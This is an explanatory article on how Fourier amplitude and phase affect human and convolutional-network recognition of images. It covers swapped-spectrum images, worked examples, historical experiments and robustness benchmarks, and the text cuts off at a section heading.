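# Amplitude and phase in image recognition: what people and neural networks rely on

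## Amplitude, phase and how two images are swapped

A digital image is a grid of brightness values. It can also be described as a sum of waves, which are regular stripes of light and dark that vary in width and direction. The Fourier transform calculates each wave's amplitude, which is the strength of the stripes, and its phase, which is their position. A computer can combine the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another to make a new picture, in which people usually see the picture that supplied the phases. Image-recognition software can classify the new picture differently. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) shows an image made from the phases of a revolver and the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. It still looks like a revolver to a person, but a neural network labelled it a jigsaw puzzle.

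That network was a convolutional network, a type of program that passes small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and outputs a score for each category in its training data. If convolutional networks in general relied on amplitude where people rely on phase, this would partly explain why noise or fog that hardly affects a person's recognition can make a network fail. It would also suggest training networks on recombined pictures as a remedy. One picture can't establish that convolutional networks in general behave this way, and how to interpret the result depends heavily on what a swap changes in an image and what a test with swapped images measures.

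### The transform

Take a grey picture with H rows and W columns, and write x(h, w) for the brightness at row h and column w. Its two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is a grid of the same size, with one coefficient for each pair of whole numbers u and v:

F(u, v) = Σₕ Σ_w x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W))

Here u counts how often the wave repeats down the picture and v how often it repeats across. Low counts belong to broad stripes, and counts near the middle of the range to the finest stripes that the grid can hold. (Beyond the middle, the same waves come round again in mirror image.) Each coefficient is a complex number R + iI, which one can picture as an arrow on a plane. The amplitude is the length of the arrow and the phase is its angle:

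A = √(R² + I²), P = the angle of R + iI, F = A · e^(iP)

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, write the phase as arctan(I/R), and so do Chen and colleagues. As written, that formula gives opposite arrows the same phase, since −1 + i and 1 − i have the same ratio. Working code uses a version of the arctangent that takes into account the signs of both I and R. A coefficient of zero has no phase because its arrow has no length.

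The amplitudes make up the amplitude spectrum, which many engineers call the magnitude, and the phases make up the phase spectrum. In the lecture slides *Magnitude and Phase*, Kundur explains that magnitude determines how much of each wave is present and phase determines how the waves line up. Alignment produces edges, because where many waves of different widths pass from dark to light at the same place, their sum changes sharply.

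The coefficient F(0, 0) is the sum of all the pixels. Brightness is never negative, so this coefficient has phase zero in any ordinary picture, and its amplitude alone determines the average brightness. Because pixels are real numbers, the other coefficients mostly come in pairs with equal amplitudes and opposite phases. Swapping the amplitude or phase spectra of two pictures preserves this pairing, so the resulting pictures also have real pixel values.

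### The swap

Let the phase donor and the amplitude donor be two pictures of the same size. A swapped image comes from five steps:

1. Transform both pictures.
2. Keep the phase spectrum P of the phase donor and the amplitude spectrum A of the amplitude donor.
3. At every frequency, form the new coefficient A · e^(iP).
4. Apply the inverse transform, which adds the waves up again and returns pixel values.
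5. Clip the result, that is, move any value below the permitted range of brightness up to its floor and any value above it down to its ceiling.

For a colour picture, all of these steps apply to the red, green and blue channels separately. Xu and colleagues compute the transform this way. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the first four steps but no rule for clipping or colour.

When the swap is done separately on each colour channel, the swapped image takes its overall brightness and tint from the amplitude donor, because the amplitude at zero frequency sets each channel's average. It also takes its contrast from the amplitude donor, because the sum of the squared amplitudes at all other frequencies is proportional to the variance of the pixels. A network that recognised oranges by their colour would therefore tend to give a swapped image the label of its amplitude donor, even if the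 network used no texture or fine detail.

### Four pixels by hand

A row of four pixels is enough to work the procedure through. Let x = (3, 1, 0, 0), which is brightest at the first pixel, and y = (0, 1, 1, 2), which is brightest at the fourth. In one dimension with four pixels, the factors in the transform are only 1, −i, −1 and i. The second coefficient of x, for example, is 3·1 + 1·(−i) = 3 − i. The full transforms are (4, 3−i, 2, 3+i) for x and (4, −1+i, −2, −1−i) for y. The last coefficient mirrors the second, which leaves a constant and two waves:

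| Component | Amplitude in x | Phase in x | Amplitude in y | Phase in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 0° | 4 | 0° |
| Slow wave (one cycle) | 3.16 | −18° | 1.41 | 135° |
| Fast wave (two cycles) | 2 | 0° | 2 | 180° |

Combining the phase of x with the amplitude of y means shortening the arrow 3 − i and its mirror image from length 3.16 to 1.41 without turning them, so 3 − i becomes about 1.34 − 0.45i. The other coefficients don't change, because the two rows have equal amplitudes there. The inverse transform gives about (2.17, 0.72, 0.83, 0.28), with its peak at the first pixel, as in x. The opposite combination, the phase of y with the amplitude of x, gives about (−0.62, 0.38, 1.62, 2.62), with its peak at the fourth pixel, as in y.

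The phases determine which pixel is brightest because they set where each wave crests. With the phases of x, the slow wave crests just beside the first pixel and the fast wave crests on the first and third, so the two reinforce each other fully only at the first. With the phases of y, the slow wave crests halfway between the third and fourth pixels and the fast wave crests on the second and fourth, so they reinforce each other at the fourth. No choice of positive amplitudes can move either peak. The amplitudes still affect the other pixels. The second pixel of x is brighter than the third, but in the swapped row with x's phases, the third is brighter. A photograph has thousands of waves with less tidy phases, so there is no guarantee that every feature stays in place.

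The second swapped row also contains a negative pixel, which no screen can show. Clipping raises this first pixel from −0.62 to 0, which adds 0.62 to every coefficient. The slow wave's coefficient goes from −2.24 + 2.24i to −1.62 + 2.24i, so its amplitude falls from 3.16 to 2.76 and its phase changes from 135° to 126°. The clipped row therefore no longer has exactly the amplitude of x or the phase of y. In a photograph, the size of this error depends on how many pixels fall outside the displayable range and by how much.

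### What each spectrum holds

If x is shifted one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, the row becomes (0, 3, 1, 0). Its transform is (4, −1−3i, −2, −1+3i). The amplitudes are still 4, 3.16, 2 and 3.16, but the slow wave has turned by 90° and the fast one by 180°. In general, a shift by Δh rows and Δw columns multiplies each coefficient by e^(−2πi(uΔh/H + vΔw/W)), which has length one and so changes only the phase. Gladilin and Eils (2015), in *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision*, use this Fourier shift theorem to find how far one picture has moved relative to another. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, offer the theorem as one informal reason why phase matters so much, because phase records the location of events such as lines and points, and much of what makes a picture intelligible is where those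 events are.

The same theorem makes amplitude attractive as an input for a classifier. A cat remains a cat when it moves ten pixels to the left, and the move leaves the amplitude spectrum unchanged (strictly, only if the picture wraps round at its borders). The phases all turn by different angles, and only the relations between them are preserved. A program that learns from raw phases has to discover those relations, whereas amplitude already does not depend on position. However, amplitude cannot distinguish some pictures that look quite different. Kundur notes that a sound recording has the same magnitude spectrum played forwards and backwards, and by the same argument a picture keeps its amplitude spectrum when rotated by 180 degrees.

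The amplitude spectrum holds exactly the same information as the image's autocorrelation. To compute the autocorrelation, we multiply every pixel by the pixel d places further on, wrapping round at the end, and add up the products, repeating this for every d. For x, the sums are (10, 3, 0, 3). The 10 is 3² + 1², and each 3 comes from the one pair of bright neighbours. The Fourier transform of this list is (16, 10, 4, 10), which are the squares of the amplitudes 4, 3.16, 2 and 3.16. The same relation holds for every image, in one dimension or two. The amplitude spectrum therefore describes how the brightness of pairs of points is related, for each distance and direction between them.

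An edge involves many pixels at once, so relationships between pairs of pixels are not enough to specify it. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, illustrate this with two pictures. They made the first from random Fourier coefficients scaled to the amplitudes typical of natural scenes, which produced a cloudy pattern without edges or contours. For the second, they flattened the amplitude spectrum of a natural image (whitening), and its lines, edges and contours remained clearly visible. According to *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026), early work suggested that people use only pairwise information to tell structured patterns from noise, but later work found that phase dominates perception.

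In natural scenes, finer stripes are typically weaker. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece with no buildings or roads in them, and measured the average amplitude at each spatial frequency f, the number of cycles across the picture. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so stripes half as wide were about half as strong. Field warned that six photographs might be a biased sample, but the finding has held up. Simoncelli and Olshausen cite many measurements in which power, the square of amplitude, falls as 1/f^p with p near 2. Field named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

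His explanation starts from viewing distance, which changes the scale at which a scene appears. If scenes have the same contrast at every scale on average, the band of frequencies from f to 2f must hold the same energy whatever the value of f. In the two-dimensional frequency plane, this band is a ring whose area grows as f², so the power at each point must fall as 1/f² and the amplitude as 1/f. Others have traced the rule to edges, which themselves have a 1/f² power spectrum, or to the particular mix of sizes and distances of objects in the world.

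Because photographs share this spectrum, two that exchange amplitudes each receive a falling curve much like their own. Their phases have no such common pattern, so a swap alters phase much more than amplitude. Some of the dominance of phase in these pictures therefore comes from the properties of photographs rather than from human vision. Even setting the amplitude to one at every frequency does limited harm, because it acts mainly as a filter that strengthens fine detail and therefore edges. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues, 1979) makes this point but cautions that the account is not precise enough to be a complete explanation. *Amplitude swapping*, a demonstration page for an image-processing package, notes that amplitude may dominate instead for textures whose spectrum is concentrated in a few places. Woven cloth is probably one example, since the regular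 spacing of its threads should produce strong peaks far above the usual curve.

### Available information, reliance and sensitivity

The statement that networks "use amplitude" can mean several things, and writers often slide from one to another.

Available information is what a model could learn about the label from one spectrum alone. Researchers can measure it by training a new model on images that keep only that spectrum, with the other set to a constant, and testing its accuracy on new images of the same kind. Reliance is the extent to which a trained model or a person answers with the category of the amplitude donor or the phase donor when the two categories differ. Swapped images test this. Sensitivity is how much the answers change when an experimenter disturbs one spectrum and leaves the other alone, for instance by adding random angles to the phases.

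A program could tell the four-pixel rows x and y apart by finding the brightest pixel and answering "x" if it is the first and "y" if it is the fourth. It could instead measure the amplitude of the slow wave, which is 3.16 for x and 1.41 for y, and answer "x" if it exceeds 2. Both rules are always right on the original rows, and either spectrum contains enough information to identify the label. On both swapped rows, however, the brightest-pixel rule follows the phase donor and the slow-wave rule follows the amplitude donor. Accuracy on ordinary images could not have revealed this difference. Phase noise doesn't affect the slow-wave rule at all. The rule also tolerates a fair amount of disturbance in amplitude, because the slow wave of x can lose a third of its strength before the answer changes. A swap alters the amplitude enough to change the answer, but a gentler disturbance may not.

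Research on whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture has run into the same difficulty. Its standard test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one category with the surface of another. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that such images show which cue dominates when the two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network may still encode shape in its middle layers when texture determines the output. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the test may confuse how conspicuous a cue is with how much the network depends on it, since one cue can dominate because of how the image was made. Both objections also apply to swapped images, where the strength of the two cues depends on the pair of pictures.

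The usual score hides something as well. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula for shape bias as the number of answers that match the shape category, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture category. For swapped images the counterpart is

phase share = N(phase donor) / (N(phase donor) + N(amplitude donor))

The phase share leaves out answers that match neither donor. If a network sees 1,000 swapped images and assigns 30 to the phase donor's category, 10 to the amplitude donor's and 960 to something else, its phase share is 75%. A network that splits the thousand 750 to 250 has the same share. The first network has mostly stopped recognising anything, so the phase share is worth little without the raw counts.

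Comparing sensitivity to phase and amplitude requires a common measure, because phase is measured in degrees and amplitude is not. A reasonable one is the distance the arrow's tip moves. Turning the phase by 20° moves the tip as far as changing the amplitude by about 35%, so an experiment that compared 20° of phase noise with a 10% change in amplitude would be biased towards finding greater sensitivity to phase. Everyday disturbances affect phase and amplitude together. Noise added to the pixels changes both spectra, as clipping did in the four-pixel row, and it can turn the phase furthest where the amplitude is small, which in natural images is at high frequencies.

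### Attacks, corruptions and how researchers score them

Much of the interest in amplitude and phase comes from the hope of making networks more robust. Robustness has two standard meanings, one of which is resistance to deliberate attack. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from the network itself to cause a wrong answer. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a limit ε. The common limit of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by at most 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

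Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks for such a change in repeated steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the network's loss (a number that is high when the network is wrong) with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single such step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical setup of 20 or 100 PGD steps with ε = 8/255 and a step size of ε/10, so a pixel can reach the limit after ten steps in one direction.

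The share of images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack is its robust accuracy. This is an upper estimate of its true robustness, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed, and a defence can look strong merely because it spoils the gradients that PGD needs. AutoAttack addresses this problem by combining four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack tries random square patches without using gradients. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by it. The leaderboard entries that *VanillaBench* draws on include 98 models for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet at a smaller limit of 4/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs AutoAttack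 without FAB on a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its accuracies are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

Adversarial training is the main defence. During training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each batch of images to fool the current version of the network, which then learns to label the perturbed images correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks misclassified 17.3% of clean images on average across four designs, compared with 5.4% after standard training.

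The other meaning of robustness is the ability to handle image damage that was not designed to fool the network. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are altered copies of the test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 by 32 pixel pictures in 10 and 100 categories respectively, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger training pictures in 1,000 categories. The altered copies contain 15 common types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity. Researchers keep these corruptions out of training.

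On ImageNet-C the usual score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption c, one adds up the network's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and a score of 100 matches AlexNet. Chen and colleagues list 80.6 for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, after standard training. This means the network made about four-fifths as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 80.6% of the images wrong. For the CIFAR versions they report the plain average error rate, so CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C figures are not on the same scale.

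## 1979 to 1993: phase decides what a swapped image looks like

The first demonstrations of this result were simpler than a swap. For *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim, Kopec and Pohlig of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set every amplitude of a photograph to one, kept its phases and transformed the result back into an image. This phase-only picture was easy to recognise and looked like the original with its fine detail strengthened and noise added. A magnitude-only picture, which keeps the amplitudes and sets every phase to zero, shows a small bright region on a dark background and looks nothing like the original.

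Engineers already knew in 1979 that phase decides what a picture looks like, and the new experiment was with sound. Four researchers gave every frequency in a whole recorded sentence, "Line up at the screen door", the same amplitude and kept the phases. The sentence remained fully intelligible. When they kept only the amplitudes, the result sounded vaguely like speech, but no one could make out any words.

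A magnitude-only picture is a harsh test of amplitude because setting every phase to zero makes all the waves crest at the same corner, which produces the bright region there. A swap is fairer in this respect because both sets of phases come from real pictures. Oppenheim and Lim published one in 1981, in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*. They swapped the phases of two photographs, and each new picture looked more like the photograph that supplied its phases. Doing the same with two spoken sentences gave the same result.

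Crystallographers had seen the same effect earlier. They can measure the amplitudes of a crystal's structure by X-ray diffraction, but not the phases, so they have a practical interest in how much each contributes. Oppenheim and Lim reproduce tests that Srinivasan reported in 1961. One test combined the phases of a tyrosine compound with the amplitudes of an entirely different structure, and the peaks of electron density fell close to the atoms of the tyrosine compound. Another test shuffled the compound's own amplitudes at random among the frequencies.

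These researchers printed a few examples and left readers to see the resemblance. Only later studies measured recognition by scoring observers' answers.

### Why edges survive a change of amplitude

A square wave shows why an edge, where many waves rise together, stays put when their amplitudes change. Take one that jumps from dark to light at x = 0. Apart from a constant factor, it is the sum

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …

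At x = 0 every term crosses zero with a slope of 1, because the waves' heights shrink in proportion to their wavelengths. A hundred terms therefore give a slope of 100. If we multiply the terms by any positive numbers, they all still rise at x = 0, so the edge stays in place, though it may look softer or sharper. If we keep the amplitudes but choose the phases at random, the slopes at x = 0 mostly cancel, and the total slope typically has a magnitude of about 7 (the square root of 100/2).

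The same reasoning applies to whole pictures. If a wave has amplitude A in the phase donor and B in the amplitude donor, multiplying its coefficient in the phase donor by the positive number B/A gives its coefficient in the swapped image. Doing this for every wave filters the phase donor. The filter replaces each pixel with a copy of one fixed pattern, the kernel, scaled by the pixel's brightness, and adds up the copies. The kernel is the inverse transform of the ratios B/A. Because these ratios are all positive, the kernel's waves all crest at its centre and produce a peak there. A line or point in the phase donor therefore stays in place, with some blur or ripple around it.

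The four-pixel rows used earlier, x = (3, 1, 0, 0) and y = (0, 1, 1, 2), illustrate both cases. The kernel (0.72, 0, 0.28, 0) turns x into the row with x's phases and y's amplitudes. This swapped row is 72% of x in its original place plus 28% of x moved two pixels along, which is why its third pixel is brighter than its second. Changing y's phases to those of x gives the same row, but the kernel is then (−0.45, 0.72, 0.45, 0.28). Its central value is negative and its largest value is one pixel away, so the features of y move and partly reverse.

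### Recovering a picture from its phases

Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, proved that for most finite signals the phases determine the whole signal apart from its overall scale. A row x of N numbers can be treated as the coefficients of a polynomial, X(z) = Σ x[n] z⁻ⁿ, whose value at z = e^(iω) is the Fourier transform at frequency ω. If the first number is not zero, no root of the polynomial lies on the unit circle, and no two roots are reciprocals of each other, then any row of length N with the same phases as x at N − 1 different frequencies between 0 and π is a positive multiple of x.

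The condition on reciprocal roots excludes cases in which phase is ambiguous. For example, the rows (1, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 1) are both symmetrical about their middle number, and at every frequency both have the same phase as a single spike in the middle, so no method could tell them apart by phase. The two roots of each row's polynomial multiply to 1, so the condition excludes both rows.

The number of frequencies also matters, and it explains why a swap is possible. For four pixels, the theorem requires three frequencies between 0 and π, but the ordinary four-point transform supplies only one, the slow wave. So x and the swapped row (2.17, 0.72, 0.83, 0.28) can have identical phases without being multiples of each other. If we append four zeros to each row and take an eight-point transform, we get three such frequencies, and the two rows' phases differ. At the lowest frequency between 0 and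 π, x has a phase of about −11° and the swapped row about −32°.

Hayes and colleagues gave two methods of recovery. One solves a set of linear equations, and with it they recovered a 12 by 12 picture that looked the same as the original. The other is iterative:

1. Combine the known phases of the padded signal with a guess at the amplitudes, for example a constant.
2. Transform back, and set to zero everything outside the region that the signal is known to occupy.
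3. Transform again, keep the new amplitudes, restore the known phases and repeat.

The total squared error never increases from one round to the next. With a transform of 128 points, 1,000 rounds recovered a sequence of eight numbers to three decimal places. Oppenheim and Lim later showed a 128 by 128 picture recovered with an accelerated version. After 50 rounds, it was visually indistinguishable from the original. They also warned that both methods are sensitive to phase errors, and that a 256 by 256 picture would require about 65,000 equations.

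Hayes and colleagues found that reconstructing an image from amplitude requires much more restrictive conditions than reconstructing it from phase. Replacing a root with its reciprocal changes the phases but not the shape of the amplitude spectrum, so amplitude alone can't determine which of the two is correct at each root. Amplitude is still useful, and Hsiao, Ip and Millane (2003), in *Effects of Spectral Amplitude and Phase Errors on Interpretability of Images*, point out that astronomers, biologists and others reconstruct images from measured amplitudes with the help of prior knowledge about what the image can look like. The reconstruction theorems concern available information in the sense used here. They don't describe how people see a phase-only picture, because people don't solve for its missing amplitudes.

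### How much of the effect is arithmetic

A swapped image always resembles its phase donor by one simple measure, whatever the pictures show and whoever looks at them. This measure is the cosine between two pictures, which is their inner product (the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products) divided by the square root of each picture's sum of squares. The cosine is 1 if the pictures differ only in scale and about 0 if they are unrelated.

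Parseval's theorem allows us to compute the inner product from the Fourier coefficients instead, multiplying each coefficient of one picture by the complex conjugate of the other's. Let s be the swapped image, with coefficients B·e^(iP), and f its phase donor, with coefficients A·e^(iP). The phases cancel:

⟨s, f⟩ = (1/HW) Σ B·e^(iP) · A·e^(−iP) = (1/HW) Σ AB

cos(s, f) = Σ AB / √(Σ A² · Σ B²)

The right-hand side is simply the cosine between the two amplitude spectra. Amplitudes are never negative, so no term in the sum can cancel another. For the amplitude donor g, with coefficients B·e^(iQ), the result is

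cos(s, g) = Σ B² cos(P − Q) / Σ B²

If the two pictures have unrelated phases, the cosines in this sum are negative as often as positive, so the total is close to zero.

How large the first cosine is depends on the spectra. Suppose that every coefficient is an independent complex Gaussian number, meaning that its real and imaginary parts are separate draws from the same bell curve around zero. If the average of A² is σ², the average of A is σ√π/2, or about 0.89σ. The average of AB is then π/4 times the product of the two σ's, and over many frequencies

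cos(s, f) ≈ π/4 ≈ 0.79

The swapped image's correlation with the phase donor is still π/4 if the strength of the waves varies with frequency, for instance by falling as 1/f, as long as it varies the same way in both pictures. Otherwise, the correlation is π/4 times the cosine between the two average spectra. Random coefficients of this kind produce cloudy noise with no edges, and swapping two such noise patterns would still give a correlation of 0.79 with the phase donor and about 0 with the amplitude donor.

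Oppenheim and Lim cite an analysis by Kermisch of phase-only holograms, in which about 78% of the light in the reconstruction belongs to the true image and the rest is degradation. The true image's share is exactly π/4 in the series they quote from his analysis. In the Gaussian model with equally strong waves, π/4 is also the squared cosine between a phase-only picture and its original.

For the four-pixel rows, the swapped row has a cosine of about 0.93 with its phase donor x and about 0.35 with its amplitude donor y. The cosine with y is well above zero only because brightness is never negative, so the constant has the same phase in every row. If we first subtract each row's average brightness, the cosine with x is still 0.93, but the cosine with y falls to −0.95 because two varying waves are far too few for the phases to average out. In a photograph with thousands of waves, the cosine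 with the amplitude donor should be near zero once the average is removed.

Swapping phases therefore changes an image much more than swapping amplitudes. When two pictures have equal energy (the same sum of squares), the squared difference between them, as a share of that energy, is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. In the Gaussian model, this difference is 0.43 when a picture takes the other's amplitudes and 2 when it takes the other's phases, nearly five times as much. Hsiao and colleagues compared amplitude and phase damage at equal squared differences. They removed the average brightness, added random errors to the amplitudes, the phases or both, and rescaled each result to its original energy. At differences of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the three kinds of damaged image were about equally hard to interpret, and at 1.5 all were essentially unrecognisable. Reaching 1.5 through phase alone required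 adding angles of up to about 142° in either direction. Reaching it through amplitude alone requires an amplitude spectrum whose cosine similarity with the original is only 0.25, and the spectra of two photographs rarely differ that much.

Hsiao and colleagues judged these images by eye, and they caution that squared error is a poor guide to features such as edges. The cosine also does not fully explain recognition. People easily recognise phase-only photographs, yet in the Gaussian model with amplitudes falling as 1/f, a phase-only picture of 256 by 256 pixels has a cosine of only about 0.5 with its original, because flattening the spectrum moves most of the energy into fine detail. The arithmetic therefore explains which donor the swapped image resembles, while alignment at edges seems to explain why recognition is so robust. A network that names the amplitude donor has therefore named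 the picture that matches the swapped image less closely pixel by pixel, apart from average brightness and tint.

### Coarse phases are often enough

According to Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, Julesz and Schumer claimed in 1981 that the slightest scrambling of phase makes an image unrecognisable. But Piotrowski and Campbell (1982), in *A Demonstration of the Visual Importance and Flexibility of Spatial-Frequency Amplitude*, altered the spectra of pictures of common objects and found that very few phase relationships were enough for recognition. One of their methods was to quantise the phases, rounding every angle to one of a few permitted values.

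This is less surprising given the formulas above. Rounding to n equally spaced values moves each angle by at most 180°/n, and if the shifts are spread evenly over that range, the cosine between the rounded picture and the original is sin(π/n)/(π/n). For four values it is 0.90, higher than for a typical amplitude swap. For two values it drops to 0.64. Using only two values can also force a symmetry on the picture. If they are 0° and 180°, for example, every coefficient is a real number, so the picture must look the same after a half-turn. Piotrowski and Campbell also gave an example in which certain phase relationships hindered or prevented recognition.

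How much phase error people notice depends on the picture. Thomson and colleagues disturbed the phases of natural scenes, then blended each altered copy with its original so that the centre came from one version and the surround from the other. When the phases were off by about 22° on average, the disturbed centre stood out in one scene and was invisible in another. Random errors and rounding had the same visual effect when they shifted the phases by the same average amount. Thomson and colleagues interpreted work by Tadmor and Tolhurst in 1993, and by two other groups, as showing that how much amplitude and phase each affect an image's appearance depends on that image's phase spectrum.

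Amplitude affects how a picture looks even where phase decides the identity of the object. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* includes a photograph blurred by a filter that changes its amplitudes but not its phases. The photograph was then restored by replacing the damaged amplitudes with either a constant or an average taken from many other images. The paper describes the average as probably the better choice. Oppenheim and Lim later found that a picture with amplitudes averaged over five unrelated images looked more natural than one with constant amplitudes.

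### Small patches

All these experiments transformed the whole picture at once. In *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991) cut natural images into patches, transformed each patch separately and swapped the spectra patch by patch. When the patches were large, the reassembled image looked like the image that supplied the phase, as in the earlier experiments, but when they were small enough it looked like the one that supplied the amplitude.

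When patches shrink to one pixel, each has a single coefficient, whose amplitude is the pixel's brightness and whose phase is zero, so swapping amplitudes must copy the amplitude donor. In slightly larger patches, the average brightness still comes from the amplitude donor and forms a coarse copy of it. Morgan and colleagues report, however, that this average, the zero-frequency term, did not fully explain the effect. Contrast may also contribute, because each patch takes its contrast from the amplitude donor, and a map of a picture's busy and plain areas can reveal a good deal about its layout. Blurring the images beforehand made amplitude more dominant.

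Their own explanation is that, in a picture made of patches, the grid fixes the position of each patch and amplitude describes most of the texture inside it. A transform of the whole picture has no grid, so only the phases can specify where anything is. *Amplitude and Phase in the Müller-Lyer Illusion* reports a similar result for the illusion in which fins at the ends of two equal lines make them seem unequal. Hybrids with the phases of one figure and the amplitudes of the other followed the phases, except when the analysis used very small patches.

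The same reversal was already known in speech. *Phase in Speech and Pictures* describes a vocoder, a device that rebuilds speech from an analysis of short stretches of sound. The speech was highly intelligible when each stretch had correct amplitudes and zero phase, but almost completely unintelligible when each had correct phases and flat amplitudes. Phase therefore dominates in transforms over a whole sentence or picture, but it may not in a system that analyses small regions, as the early layers of a convolutional network do.

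### Textures and repeating patterns

The 1979 paper also described signals that phase alone does not keep intelligible, even when it is computed over their full length. A steady vowel is recognized by a few resonances, which are peaks in its amplitude spectrum, and flattening the spectrum removes them. Oppenheim and his colleagues proposed that a phase-only signal stays intelligible if the original amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth". Photographs of scenes usually meet this condition, but the textures that *Amplitude swapping* lists as exceptions do not.

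A pattern that repeats exactly has energy only at its repeat frequency and multiples of it, so it keeps the same period when its phases are replaced with those of another picture. Changing the phase of plain stripes only shifts them sideways. Their cosine similarity with the original stripes can then be zero or even negative, though anyone would still see the same stripes, so pixel-by-pixel similarity is a bad measure here. The cosine similarity with the phase donor is also small, because nearly all the amplitude donor's energy is in a few waves that have no special importance in the phase donor.

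The amplitude spectrum alone can also characterise an irregular texture if it has no distinct edges or objects. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011) call such textures micro-textures. In *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, they generate new samples of a micro-texture by keeping the amplitudes of an example and drawing its phases at random.

In *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, Jennings, Tseng and colleagues (2022) swapped spectra between symmetrical and random patterns of small blobs. The structure followed the phase in mirror-symmetrical and rotationally symmetrical patterns, and also when a group of blobs was repeated only twice side by side. With more than two repeats, the structure followed the amplitude, most clearly in a completely regular grid.

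They also timed twelve people looking for one symmetrical patch among random ones. Each additional patch added about 0.97 seconds to the search when the target had two repeats, 0.35 seconds with three and 0.012 seconds with four, though only the difference between three and four was statistically significant. Ten other people searched for the regular grid, and the number of patches made almost no difference to their search times. Jennings and colleagues infer that people detect highly repetitive patterns from their amplitudes, without attending to each patch in turn. The search times fit that account, but they could also reflect the spacing and grouping of the blobs, which change with the number of repeats.

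## From 2004: experiments on people with altered amplitude and phase

Readers of the early demonstrations could study a swapped picture for as long as they liked. In the experiments of the 2000s, observers saw an altered photograph for a few hundredths of a second and then said what it showed, so researchers could measure how accurately and quickly they answered. People can almost always name an ordinary scene correctly, even when it appears too briefly for their eyes to move.

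Several researchers thought this speed might come from amplitude, because computer programs could sort scenes by amplitude alone. *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) reports that a model published by Oliva and Torralba in 2001 sorted photographs into eight categories, such as coast, forest and street, with 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Adding information about where in the picture each wave was strong raised this only to 92%. Amplitude can separate such scenes because a beach's horizon produces strong horizontal stripes, while tall buildings produce strong vertical ones. Amplitude therefore holds plenty of information about a scene, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether people use it.

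### Beaches and cities

The best evidence that they do comes from *Image phase or amplitude?* (Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues, 2004), which used priming. In priming, a picture shown briefly before another may speed up the response to the second. Seventy-two people saw a prime for 10 milliseconds, then a grey screen and a changing mask for 190 milliseconds, then a target for 20 milliseconds. The target was an intact photograph of a beach or a city, and people pressed a button as soon as they recognised it. In a second experiment, with ten people, some primes were swapped images, which combined the amplitude of one category with the phase of the other. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

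| Prime | Same category as target | Other category | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | 379 | 397 | 18 |
| Amplitude kept, phases random | 395 | 410 | 15 |
| Phases kept, amplitudes constant | 373 | 375 | 2 |
| Second experiment: amplitude kept, phases random | 345 | 363 | 18 |
| Second experiment: swapped image, by category of amplitude donor | 335 | 352 | 17 |

Amplitude alone helped about as much as the whole photograph, and phase alone didn't help. A swapped prime, which combined the amplitude of one category with the phase of the other, sped up responses to the category that supplied the amplitude. The figures for the second experiment are for city photographs with one dominant orientation. When the cities mixed horizontal and vertical structure, neither kind of prime made a significant difference.

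Guyader and colleagues concluded that rapid scene categorisation is based on amplitude, but their data support a narrower claim. Participants only had to recognise an intact picture shown after the altered one, and the benefit was less than 5% of the response time. The experiment also used beaches and cities because their amplitude spectra are so different. The phase-only primes may have failed because most of their energy is in fine detail, which people could have missed in 10 milliseconds. That objection doesn't apply to the swapped primes, whose amplitudes came from real photographs.

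### Finding animals through phase noise

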